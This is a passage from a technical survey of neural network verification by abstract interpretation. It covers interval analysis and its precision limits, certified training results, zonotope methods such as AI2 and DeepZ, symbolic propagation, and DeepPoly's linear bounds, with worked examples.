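For x in [0, 2], the sum gives 1 − [0, 2] + [0, 1] = [−1, 2], which is too wide because x occurs twice. The nested version gives max(0, 1 − [0, 2]) = max(0, [−1, 1]) = [0, 1], which is the true range. Baader and colleagues use a similar pair of networks for this function to show that approximating a function well isn't enough to make a network provable.

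### How the bounds grow with depth

Urban's aircraft network, whose interval analysis ended in the alarm described earlier, has four hidden layers of three neurons. Urban lists the upper bounds after each layer:

| Hidden layer | Upper bounds of its three neurons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.14, 3.29, 5.02 |
| 2 | 25.30, 27.34, 18.63 |
| 3 | 118.99, 155.15, 162.18 |
| 4 | 1054.08, 0, 191.11 |

(The 0 is a small success for boxes. That neuron has only negative weights and no bias, and its inputs are never negative, so its ReLU always returns 0.)

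Large bounds are not necessarily imprecise, since large weights also increase the true range. To separate imprecision from the effect of large weights, Mao and colleagues study networks without ReLUs, where they can compute both the true range and the interval bounds. With input radius r, the true radius after layers W1 to WL is |WL···W1|·r, while intervals give |WL|···|W1|·r. The interval radius can be larger because taking absolute values before multiplying the matrices prevents terms with opposite signs from cancelling.

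The example program's two hidden layers, which both use the matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), show this effect. Without the ReLUs, the two layers together double each input, because W·W is twice the identity matrix. Inputs of radius 1 therefore give outputs of radius 2, but interval analysis computes a radius of 4. After ten such layers, the true radius is 32 and the interval radius is 1,024.

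Mao and colleagues define tightness as the ratio of the true radius to the interval radius. In this example, it is 1/2 after two layers and 1/32 after ten. For networks with random initial weights, they prove that tightness falls polynomially with layer width and exponentially with the number of layers.

They also work out when intervals lose no precision. In a two-layer network without ReLUs, each path from an input to an output passes through one hidden neuron and contributes the product of its two weights. Intervals are exact on every box if and only if, for each pair of an input and an output, these products never have opposite signs. Networks with no negative weights meet this condition, as do some others. The condition is still very restrictive, because if no weights are zero and there are d inputs and d outputs, one can freely choose the signs of only 2d − 1 of the d² overall effects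 of inputs on outputs (199 of 10,000 when d = 100).

A ReLU never makes an interval wider, so the radius at the output is at most the product of the matrices |W|, multiplied by the input radii. For x13 this limit is 12, and the actual interval radius is 4. The limit is proportional to the size of the input region, which is one reason why splitting the region into smaller pieces helps.

A 2026 result by Campion and colleagues on abstract Lipschitz continuity might give a better limit. An ordinary function is Lipschitz continuous with constant k if two outputs are never more than k times as far apart as their inputs. Campion and colleagues apply the same condition to properties of the data, such as the smallest interval around a set of values. They prove, under mild assumptions about the distance measure, that a program that meets this condition has an analysis that adds no imprecision of its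 own. If the analysis approximates the inputs differently, its error is at most k times the largest distance between an input and its approximation.

Their theorem doesn't bound the loss described here, because it concerns the best possible analysis of the whole program, which for x13 would return [1, 3]. The loss occurs because an interval analyser instead combines the best result for each statement. No limit that depends only on k could bound this loss. The program 1000·x − 1000·x always returns 0, so it satisfies the condition with k = 0, but for x in [0, 1] interval analysis returns [−1000, 1000].

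### What some network can achieve

Since the same function can have both precise and imprecise networks, one can ask whether every function has a network that intervals analyse well. Baader and colleagues prove that it does, up to any chosen error. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let δ > 0. Then there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in that set,

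[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B, and n#(B) is the result of the interval analysis. The same network works for all boxes, large and small. For a box that contains a single point, the theorem reduces to the classical result that networks can approximate any continuous function.

The proof cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. For each slice, it builds a small network that outputs 0 where f is well below the slice and δ/2 where f is well above it. The sum of these outputs plus min f approximates f. Each small network ends by cutting off values that are too large, using 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which limits the error in analyzing each slice to the slice's height. For a given box, intervals are exact for slices far below l or far above u. For slices between l and u, they return the whole range from 0 to δ/2, which is correct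 because f crosses those slices. Errors can occur only in the few slices near l and u.

The paper's example is f(x) = 3x − x³ between −2 and 2, with five slices of height 0.8, so δ is 1.6. On [−1, 1] the function ranges from −2 to 2, and the interval analysis of the network returns [−2, 1.2]. The analysis is sound for the network, but the network only approximates f, so the upper bound can be below the true maximum of f.

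Wang and colleagues extend the theorem from ReLUs to a large class of activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh. Both theorems assume exact real arithmetic, though a version for floating-point numbers also exists. The networks in both proofs are enormous because they use a grid over the input space. Even with only two cells per pixel, the grid for an MNIST image would have 2^784 cells.

Wang and colleagues show that no efficient construction can work in general, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, although a cleverer construction could be smaller. If an algorithm could quickly turn any network into an equivalent one that intervals analyse precisely, a single interval analysis would give the range of the original network. For a network with outputs between 0 and 1, finding that range with any error below 1/2 is at least as hard as an NP-complete problem, while an error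 of 1/2 is easy to achieve.

### What no network can achieve

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line: −2 and 2, which should have negative outputs, and 0, which should have a positive output. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust around each of them for every radius below 1, as the function 1 − |x| is. They prove that no ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, can be verified with intervals as robust around all three points for every radius below 1.

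Such a network must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity its output is 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network has the same output at two different inputs, interval analysis of some interval strictly between them gives bounds that include that output. So there is an interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 for which the bounds include 0. The bounds for any interval containing [a, b] also include 0, so the proof fails for some radius below 1.

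The natural network for 1 − |x| is 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x). For x in [−ε, ε], interval analysis gives 1 − [0, ε] − [0, ε] = [1 − 2ε, 1], so it cannot prove that the output is positive when ε ≥ 0.5, although the true minimum, 1 − ε, is positive for all ε < 1.

The limit and the approximation theorem are consistent because the theorem gives a network for each radius below 1, while the limit rules out a single network that works for all of them. For radius 0.99, the function 1 − |x| is at least 0.01 on [−0.99, 0.99], so the theorem with δ = 0.005 gives a network whose interval lower bound is at least 0.005. The same network works around −2 and 2. Radius 0.999 requires a smaller δ and therefore a different network. Any fixed error eventually becomes too large as the radius approaches 1, because the function gets arbitrarily close to 0 near the boundary.

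*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes more fully which functions have a network that intervals analyse without error. Every monotone piecewise linear function of one variable has one. The network is a sum of steps like the nested network above. All the steps reach their minimum at one end of the input interval and their maximum at the other, so adding their bounds gives the exact bounds of the sum. The absolute value function has no such network. With two or more inputs, even max(x, y) has none, and this remains true for the most precise methods that approximate each ReLU separately.

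For networks with one hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger limit, which applies even if the intervals stay well away from the boundary. Their proof uses points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with outputs that alternate between −1 and 1. For any radius α up to 1, interval analysis cannot prove robustness with that radius once there are 2/α + 5 points (rounded up), which is 25 points for α = 0.1. Such a network can be robust on any number of these points, but its graph must zigzag, and each bend requires a neuron. At one end of the line many neurons are active at once. Their slopes have opposite signs and largely cancel in the function, but the widths of their intervals add up. The approximation theorem avoids this limit by using more layers.

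Mirman and colleagues suggest that these limits help explain why provably robust networks are much less accurate than ordinary ones. The three-point theorem is weak evidence for this because it assumes that robustness must be proved right up to the boundary between classes. Benchmarks require proofs only within a fixed small radius, where the approximation theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists whenever a robust classifier exists. The practical problem is finding such a network of reasonable size.

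### Training networks for interval analysis

Training can look for such a network by including the interval analysis. Ordinary training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores are. If class 1 of two is the correct class, the usual loss for the example program is ln(1 + exp(x12 − x11)). Interval training replaces the difference x12 − x11 with its upper bound over the whole input region. Here that bound is 1, so the loss is ln(1 + e), or about 1.31. The true maximum of the difference is −1, which gives a loss of about 0.31. The interval loss is never below the true worst-case loss. If training brings the interval loss below ln 2, or about 0.69, the upper bound is negative, which proves the property.

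The main alternative is adversarial training, which searches the region for inputs with a high loss and trains on those. The search can miss the worst input and so underestimate the worst-case loss. The resulting networks withstand attacks well but are hard to verify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) for a radius of 2/255, or two of the 255 brightness steps of a pixel. The network withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.41% of the images, but their verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

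Interval training changes the network to suit the analysis. Mao and colleagues found that it raises tightness almost to 1, while training methods without intervals barely raise it. Interval training also lowers ordinary accuracy, because high tightness restricts the signs of the weights, as described above. They also found that wider layers, but not more layers, improved certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness.

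Tighter bounds have repeatedly trained worse networks than looser ones, even though they estimate the worst-case loss more accurately. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) attributes this to discontinuity and high sensitivity in the loss, both of which intervals avoid. Some tighter methods choose between two lower bounds for each unstable ReLU, so a tiny change in a weight can switch the choice and make the loss jump. A highly sensitive loss responds strongly and erratically to changes in the weights. In experiments on MNIST, CROWN, a method with adaptive lower bounds, had the most discontinuities. DeepZ, which uses zonotopes, was continuous but became highly sensitive early in training.

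This finding concerns optimisation, so it doesn't show that precision itself is harmful. Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that, for functions of one variable, tighter methods can analyse more functions exactly and allow more networks that compute the same function. A better way of training with tight bounds might therefore produce better networks.

Recent methods still use intervals but rely on them less. SABR runs the interval analysis on a small box around an adversarial input instead of the whole region. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the interval loss and the adversarial loss. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the adversarial loss with one that trains the network to give perturbed images the same class probabilities that an adversarially trained network gives the originals. When they lowered the weight of the interval loss from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a harder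 image collection, ordinary accuracy rose throughout, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

These mixed losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss. This doesn't affect the guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the trained network and its proofs don't depend on how the weights were obtained.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table shows the results Melis and colleagues report for ReLU networks. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. The verifier combines linear bounds with case splitting, so it can prove more than intervals alone can.

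| Images and radius | Interval training only | MTL-IBP | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 99.18 / 98.37 | 99.25 / 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 98.85 / 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.21 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

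Mixed losses have helped a great deal at small radii, but there has been little progress at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In 2019, Baader and colleagues gave 32.04% as the best certified accuracy at that radius, and ReLU networks have gained less than four percentage points in the seven years since. SortNet, a specialised design without ReLUs, reaches 40.39%. Ordinary networks without any guarantee classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

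The small differences between methods may not mean much. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that every method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing one setting of each can mislead. They searched automatically for the best settings across the whole range of this trade-off. Better settings alone improved both ordinary and certified accuracy for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet by about two percentage points, whereas in the table AD-CERT leads MTL-IBP in certified accuracy by less than half a point. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, plain interval training was among the best methods when ordinary accuracy was the priority.

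Kaulen and colleagues also criticise the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images, though they followed it in their main experiments to allow comparison with earlier work. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search using images held out from the training data, every method did worse.

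## Zonotopes and symbolic expressions: keeping variables related

An interval analyser fails to prove the example property because a box does not record that x11 and x12 both depend on x10. An analyser can record such dependencies by storing a formula for each variable instead of two bounds, as zonotope analysis and symbolic propagation both do. These two methods handle affine assignments the same way but unstable ReLUs differently.

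### Affine forms and noise symbols

An affine form describes a variable as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols:

x = c + a1·ε1 + ... + am·εm.

Each noise symbol εi stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1. Several variables can share a symbol, which then has the same value in all of them. A zonotope is the set of points that a list of affine forms produces as the noise symbols take every combination of values. The coefficients of one symbol in all the forms make up a vector called a generator.

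An input box needs one noise symbol per input. An input between l and u has the form (l + u)/2 + ((u − l)/2)·ε. In the example program, x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2.

The smallest value of an affine form is c minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, and the largest is c plus that sum. Goubault and Putot (2009), in *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions*, use the example

x = 20 − 4·ε1 + 2·ε3 + 3·ε4 and y = 10 − 2·ε1 + ε2 − ε4.

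Here x lies between 11 and 29, and y between 6 and 14. These ranges alone bound x − 2·y between −17 and 17. Subtracting twice y's form from x's cancels ε1 and leaves −2·ε2 + 2·ε3 + 5·ε4, which lies between −9 and 9.

The transformer for an affine assignment replaces each variable on the right-hand side with its form and collects terms. This is exact because every choice of values for the noise symbols gives a point of the old zonotope, and the new form gives the value the program would compute from that point under the same choice. The form of x − x is therefore 0. For the ten affine layers in the previous section, zonotopes give the true radius of 32, while intervals gave 1,024.

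Albarghouthi traces the zonotope domain to Girard's 2005 work on hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching. Goubault and Putot developed the domain for numerical programs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) extends it to robustness properties that are not tied to one input.

### AI2: splitting and joining

Zonotopes can represent a stable ReLU exactly. If its input is never negative, the output has the same affine form as the input, and if its input is never positive, the output is 0. An unstable ReLU requires an approximation because zonotopes are convex.

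AI2 treats a ReLU like any other branch in a program. It intersects the zonotope with the condition of each branch, applies the branch, and joins the two results into one zonotope. Gehr and colleagues demonstrate this on the four points from the first section, starting from the same zonotope as there,

(1 + 0.5·ε1 + 0.5·ε2, 2 + 0.5·ε1 + 0.5·ε3).

The network computes 2·x1 − x2 and x2 and applies a ReLU to each. The property is that the second output is at least as large as the first. The analysis takes five steps:

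1. The affine function gives (0.5·ε1 + ε2 − 0.5·ε3, 2 + 0.5·ε1 + 0.5·ε3). The first coordinate ranges from −2 to 2 and the second from 1 to 3.
2. AI2 splits this zonotope at the sign of the first coordinate. For the nonnegative part it restricts ε2 to [0, 1], and for the negative part to [−1, 0]. The forms stay the same.
3. The first branch leaves its part unchanged. The second branch sets the first coordinate to 0, which leaves the segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3).
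4. The segment lies inside the other part, so the join is simply that other part.
5. The second ReLU changes nothing because its input is at least 1.

The second output minus the first is now 2 + ε3 − ε2. Since ε2 is between 0 and 1, the difference is at least 0, which proves the property. However, the final zonotope includes points whose first coordinate is as low as −1, so the analysis cannot prove that this ReLU output is nonnegative.

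Restricting ε2 is sound here because the restricted zonotope still contains every point of the original with a nonnegative first coordinate. The point (0.5, 2), for example, comes from ε1 = 1, ε2 = −0.5 and ε3 = −1, which the restriction excludes, but also from ε1 = 0, ε2 = 0.5 and ε3 = 0, which it allows. After the restriction, the noise symbols no longer identify the input a point came from, but this is harmless because AI2 has overwritten the earlier values and never combines them with the result.

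When a program reuses earlier variables, this link to the inputs matters more than a tight shape. Goubault and Putot bound f(x) − x for x between −1 and 1, where f(x) is x + 1 if x is at least 0 and x − 1 otherwise. With x = ε1, one way of joining the branches gives f(x) = ε1 + η, where η is a new noise symbol, so the difference is η and lies in [−1, 1]. Another zonotope fits the pairs (x, f(x)) more tightly but describes them entirely with new symbols. Subtracting ε1 then cancels no terms, and the range grows to [−3, 3].

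The split can also fail to help. In the example program, x3 = ε1 + ε2 and x4 = ε1 − ε2. The condition x3 ≥ 0 keeps the points (x3, x4) = (0, 2) and (0, −2), where (ε1, ε2) is (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Neither symbol's range can shrink, so x5 can still be as low as −2 on the branch x5 = x3. After the join, x5 has the range [−2, 2], whereas intervals give [0, 2].

Joins also take a lot of computation. Two zonotopes generally have several minimal zonotopes containing them, rather than a single best one. For example, joining the forms 1 + ε1 and 1 + 2·ε1 can give 1 + 1.5·ε1 + 0.5·η, which equals the first if η = −ε1 and the second if η = ε1. The most precise join that Goubault and Putot describe can add a new noise symbol for every existing one. They also give a less precise join that takes less computation and adds at most one new symbol for each variable.

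### DeepZ: one slanted strip

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, avoid the join. For an unstable ReLU assignment y ← max(0, x) with x between l and u, their analyser DeepZ sets

y = λ·x + μ + μ·ε, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −u·l/(2·(u − l)).

Here ε is a noise symbol that no other form contains yet. In the (x, y) plane, the formula describes a parallelogram with vertical sides at x = l and x = u and two sides of slope λ.

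The values of λ and μ minimise the area of this parallelogram. To derive them, consider the difference d(x) = max(0, x) − λ·x for a slope λ between 0 and 1. To the left of 0 it equals −λ·x, and to the right it equals (1 − λ)·x. Its minimum is therefore 0, at x = 0, and its maximum is either −λ·l or (1 − λ)·u, whichever is larger. A parallelogram that contains the graph of the ReLU must be at least that tall, so its smallest possible area is

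(u − l) · max(−λ·l, (1 − λ)·u).

As λ increases, the first term in the maximum grows and the second shrinks. The area is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives λ = u/(u − l). Both terms are then −u·l/(u − l), or 2μ. Slopes outside [0, 1] make the parallelogram taller.

Soundness follows from the same calculation, since d(x) always lies between 0 and 2μ. For any x between l and u, the value ε = d(x)/μ − 1 lies between −1 and 1, and substituting it into the formula gives

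λ·x + μ + μ·(d(x)/μ − 1) = λ·x + d(x) = max(0, x).

All other variables keep their forms and their noise values. Every point that can occur after the ReLU is therefore in the new zonotope.

For x3, which ranges from −2 to 2, λ and μ are both 0.5 and the area is 4. A horizontal strip, with λ = 0, would have an area of 8. The smallest convex shape around the graph is a triangle of area 2, but a triangle is not a zonotope.

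The area in this plane is only a guide to precision. Singh and colleagues note that minimising the volume of the whole zonotope would take too much computation, and the slope with the smallest area is not always the best one for proving a particular property. In AI2's example above, DeepZ gives the first output the form 0.5 + 0.25·ε1 + 0.5·ε2 − 0.25·ε3 + 0.5·ε4. The second output minus the first can then be as low as −0.5, so DeepZ fails to prove a property that AI2 proves.

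### DeepZ on the example program

DeepZ does prove the property of the example program. All four ReLUs appear unstable, so the analysis adds the noise symbols ε3 to ε6.

| Variable | Affine form | Range |
|---|---|---|
| x3 | ε1 + ε2 | [−2, 2] |
| x4 | ε1 − ε2 | [−2, 2] |
| x5 | 0.5 + 0.5·ε1 + 0.5·ε2 + 0.5·ε3 | [−1, 2] |
| x6 | 0.5 + 0.5·ε1 − 0.5·ε2 + 0.5·ε4 | [−1, 2] |
| x7 | 1 + ε1 + 0.5·ε3 + 0.5·ε4 | [−1, 3] |
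| x8 | ε2 + 0.5·ε3 − 0.5·ε4 | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | 1.125 + 0.75·ε1 + 0.375·(ε3 + ε4 + ε5) | [−0.75, 3] |
| x10, x12 | 0.5 + 0.5·ε2 + 0.25·ε3 − 0.25·ε4 + 0.5·ε6 | [−1, 2] |
| x11 | 2.625 + 0.75·ε1 + 0.5·ε2 + 0.625·ε3 + 0.125·ε4 + 0.375·ε5 + 0.5·ε6 | [−0.25, 5.5] |
| x13 | 2.125 + 0.75·ε1 + 0.375·(ε3 + ε4 + ε5) | [0.25, 4] |

Two cancellations make the proof possible. At x7 ← x5 + x6, the ε2 terms cancel because increasing x2 raises x3 and lowers x4. The upper bound of x7 is therefore 3 instead of the 4 that intervals give. At x13 ← x11 − x12, the whole form of x10 cancels. The ranges of x11 and x12 alone would allow x13 to be as low as −2.25.

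The table also shows that DeepZ loses some lower bounds that intervals get right. The range of x9 extends to −0.75, although no ReLU output is ever negative, because the lower side of the parallelogram is the line y = λ·x, which is below zero wherever x is negative. The lower bounds of x5 and x6 are loose for the same reason, so their sum x7 appears to reach −1, and DeepZ treats the next ReLU as unstable although x7 is never negative.

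*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* describes an extension called constrained zonotopes, which attach linear constraints to the noise symbols. An inequality constraint can express that x9 is at least 0, but a range is then no longer a simple sum of absolute values.

### Symbolic propagation

*Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses linear expressions over the program's own variables. Each input starts as a free variable with a known range. An affine assignment substitutes the expressions of earlier variables and collects terms, as with zonotopes. A ReLU whose input is never negative keeps its input's expression, and one whose input is never positive gets 0. An unstable ReLU gets a fresh variable with the range [0, u], and the analysis discards its connection to the inputs.

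In their example, x is between 4 and 6 and y is between 3 and 4. Two hidden neurons compute ReLU(2x + 3y) and ReLU(x − y), and the output is the first minus the second. The ReLU inputs range over [17, 24] and [0, 3], so they are never negative and the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The output is therefore (2x + 3y) − (x − y) = x + 4y, which lies in [16, 22], while interval arithmetic gives the wider range [14, 24].

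If y is instead between 4.5 and 5, then x − y ranges from −1 to 1.5 and its ReLU is unstable. Symbolic propagation replaces the ReLU's output with a fresh variable s between 0 and 1.5. It then bounds the network's output, 2x + 3y − s, by [20, 27], which is no better than intervals. DeepZ uses a slope of 0.6 and gets [21.2, 26.4], close to the true range of [21.5, 26].

Setting λ = 0 in DeepZ's formula gives u/2 + (u/2)·ε, which is the same as a fresh variable with the range [0, u]. Symbolic propagation therefore uses the horizontal strip, which has a larger area than DeepZ's but never includes a negative output.

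The example program shows the advantage of that lower bound. The variables x5 and x6 get fresh variables s5 and s6, each between 0 and 2. Their sum x7 lies between 0 and 4, so the ReLU that computes x9 is stable and x9 = s5 + s6. The variable x8 = s5 − s6 can have either sign, so x10 gets a fresh variable s10. Then x11 = s5 + s6 + s10 + 1 and x12 = s10, so x13 = x11 − x12 = s5 + s6 + 1, which lies between 1 and 5.

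| Variable | Intervals | DeepZ | Symbolic propagation | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x7 | [0, 4] | [−1, 3] | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x9 | [0, 4] | [−0.75, 3] | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | [1, 7] | [−0.25, 5.5] | [1, 7] | [1, 5] |
| x13 | [−1, 7] | [0.25, 4] | [1, 5] | [1, 3] |

Both methods prove the property, but neither is always more precise. Symbolic propagation finds the exact lower bound of x13, while DeepZ finds a tighter upper bound.

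Yang and colleagues prove that, for fully connected ReLU networks with a box as input region, intervals with symbolic propagation are more precise than zonotopes without it. Their proof assumes a zonotope analysis that joins the branches of an unstable ReLU and so loses all relations between the ReLU's output and other variables. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to DeepZ, as the upper bounds in the table show.

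### First experiments

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on brightened images. For a bound δ, every pixel at least as bright as 1 − δ could take any value from its original brightness up to 1. They chose ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and six bounds from 0.001 to 0.085, which gives 60 properties per dataset.

On a fully connected MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, AI2 proved 11 of the 60 properties with boxes and 43 with zonotopes. Using sets of up to 64 zonotopes raised the total only to 45. On the CIFAR-10 network of the same size, AI2 proved 25 with boxes and 35 with zonotopes. On a convolutional MNIST network, it proved 80% of the properties with zonotopes at the bounds 0.025 and 0.045, and none with boxes. Analysis with general polyhedra took several days even on the smallest networks.

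Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues, proved none of the 60 MNIST properties on the nine-layer network within an hour each. It did refute some with counterexamples, which AI2 cannot do. AI2 with zonotopes averaged less than ten seconds per property. Ten images are a small sample, but differences as large as 11 against 43 are unlikely to be due to the choice of images.

AI2 also compared ways of defending a network against FGSM, an attack that moves an image a short distance in one computed direction. The input region is a line segment, which is a zonotope with a single noise symbol. Over 20 random images, AI2 could prove robustness up to an average distance of 0.026 for an undefended network and 0.209 for one trained against a multi-step version of the attack. Two other defences reached only 0.031 and 0.042. These proofs cover only one direction per image, so they don't rule out other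 attacks.

Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on the first 100 test images of each collection, letting every pixel vary by up to ε in either direction. On an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, DeepZ was faster and much more precise than AI2. It was exactly as precise as Fast-Lin, an analyser based on linear bounds, and up to 2.5 times as fast. The table gives the results for their largest networks.

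| Network | Hidden neurons | ε | Properties proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| MNIST, residual | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

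These percentages do not apply to ordinary networks, because all the networks in the table were trained with DiffAI, which includes an abstract analysis in training. The times date from 2018. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues run the DeepZ analysis 522 times faster than ERAN, an earlier tool, on ordinary processors. DeepZ stores each coefficient as a small interval to allow for rounding, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) disputes that zonotope methods are sound for networks as people run them.

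Yang and colleagues used the same kind of brightening as AI2, but with δ up to 0.6. For one image and the nine-layer network with 1,800 hidden neurons, they counted the ReLUs that each analysis could prove stable. At δ = 0.1, the counts were 469 for intervals, 770 for join-based zonotopes, and 1,773 for intervals with symbolic propagation. At δ = 0.6, they were 177, 200, and 263. Symbolic propagation thus helps most when the input region is small, because it discards relations only at unstable ReLUs.

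The bounds can also reduce a solver's work, because it doesn't have to consider both branches of a stable ReLU. On 25 questions about an aircraft network, Reluplex took 32,992 seconds in total without these bounds and 5,076 seconds with them. The two runs gave opposite answers to one question. Yang and colleagues point out that Reluplex relies on a floating-point solver for linear constraints, which can return incorrect results.

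### Merging noise symbols

Each unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol to DeepZ's analysis. For an MNIST network with 88,500 hidden neurons, a form could contain up to 784 + 88,500 = 89,284 symbols. The computation needed for each ReLU assignment grows in proportion to the number of symbols. Larger input regions make more ReLUs unstable, so the average time for the network with 34,688 neurons more than tripled between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3.

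To limit computation, an analyser can replace many symbols with fewer, as long as the new zonotope contains the old one. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) describes two common ways of doing this.

Boxing removes a group of symbols from all forms and gives each variable a private symbol instead, whose coefficient is the sum of the absolute values of the removed ones. In the example program, x5 and x6 together use four symbols. Boxing all of them gives

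x5 = 0.5 + 1.5·η5 and x6 = 0.5 + 1.5·η6.

The ranges of x5 and x6 stay the same, but their sum x7 now ranges from −2 to 4 because nothing cancels. Continuing with DeepZ gives x13 a lower bound of −1/3, and the proof fails.

Absorption instead enlarges some of the existing generators to cover the others. The generators of ε1 and ε2 are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The generator of ε3, (0.5, 0), is half the first plus half the second, and that of ε4, (0, 0.5), is half the first minus half the second. Doubling the generators of ε1 and ε2 therefore covers all four:

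x5 = 0.5 + η1 + η2 and x6 = 0.5 + η1 − η2.

Each range is now wider, at [−1.5, 2.5]. But x7 = 1 + 2·η1 lies between −1 and 3, and x8 = 2·η2 lies between −2 and 2, as before the merge. The lower bound of x13 stays at 0.25, so the proof succeeds with half as many symbols. Which method is better depends on the next assignment as well as on how tightly the new zonotope fits.

RAZeR uses this idea by estimating, for each surplus generator, how much boxing and absorption would each widen the result of the next step, then choosing whichever would widen it less. Krsmanović and colleagues tested it on eleven simulated dynamical systems, where it gave tighter results than four established methods in almost all cases but took about 10% more time on average than the best competitor. It did worse where it predicted the next step inaccurately. In a network, the next weight matrix is known in advance, which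 should help, but Krsmanović and colleagues did not test RAZeR on networks.

*A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019) merges symbols when analyzing networks. It uses hybrid zonotopes, which give each variable one private error term in addition to the shared symbols. At chosen layers, the analysis keeps only the k shared symbols with the largest total coefficients and replaces the rest with a box, which it adds to the private terms. At other layers, it turns private terms into shared symbols. This conversion doesn't change the set of points, but it lets the terms cancel in later affine assignments. This control over the amount of computation made it possible to use the analysis while training ResNet-34, a residual network much larger than those in DeepZ's experiments.

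## Linear bounds and back-substitution

On the example program, symbolic propagation found the better lower bound for x13 and DeepZ found the better upper bound. Each method uses the same slope for the upper and lower bounds of an unstable ReLU, which is 0 in symbolic propagation and u/(u − l) in DeepZ. DeepPoly, the analyser by Singh and colleagues that the example program comes from, allows the two slopes to differ and finds both of the better bounds.

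### The abstract element

For each variable xi, DeepPoly stores

- a linear lower bound Li, which is a constant plus a weighted sum of variables with smaller indices,
- a linear upper bound Ui of the same form, and
- two numbers, li and ui.

Only the linear bounds determine which points the element stands for:

γ(a) = {x : Li(x) ≤ xi ≤ Ui(x) for every i}.

The numbers li and ui must satisfy the invariant that every point in γ(a) has li ≤ xi ≤ ui. They add no information to the linear bounds, but storing them saves work because the ReLU transformer must check whether its input can be negative, and it can look this up in the stored numbers.

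In general polyhedra, the number of constraints can grow exponentially during an analysis, but a DeepPoly element over n variables always has 2n linear constraints.

### The two transformers

For an affine assignment such as x8 ← x5 − x6, both linear bounds equal the right-hand side. This transformer is exact because the two bounds force x8 to equal x5 − x6. The numbers l8 and u8 come from back-substitution, described below.

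For a ReLU assignment y ← max(0, x), with x between l and u, there are three cases. If u ≤ 0, both linear bounds are 0. If l ≥ 0, both are x. The transformer is exact in these two cases. If the ReLU is unstable, the bounds are

λ·x ≤ y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l),

where λ is any number from 0 to 1. The numeric bounds of y are then λ·l and u.

The lower bound holds because λ·x is at most 0 when x is negative, and at most x when x is positive. The upper bound is the upper side of DeepZ's parallelogram, the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). It holds because the ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above a line segment joining two of its points.

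No straight line below the upper bound would be sound, since the ReLU itself passes through both end points. For the lower bound there is a real choice. DeepPoly chooses the λ that minimises the area between the two lines in the (x, y) plane. The gap between the lines is −λ·l at x = l and (1 − λ)·u at x = u, and it changes linearly in between, so the area is

(u − l)/2 · (−λ·l + (1 − λ)·u) = (u − l)/2 · (u − λ·(u + l)).

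This expression is linear in λ, so its minimum is at λ = 0 or λ = 1. If u < −l, the minimum is at λ = 0, with area u·(u − l)/2. If u > −l, the minimum is at λ = 1, with area −l·(u − l)/2. If u = −l, every λ gives the same area, and DeepPoly uses λ = 0.

DeepZ's parallelogram has area −u·l, which equals DeepPoly's area when u = −l and is larger otherwise. For example, when l = −1 and u = 2, DeepZ's area is 2 and DeepPoly's is 1.5.

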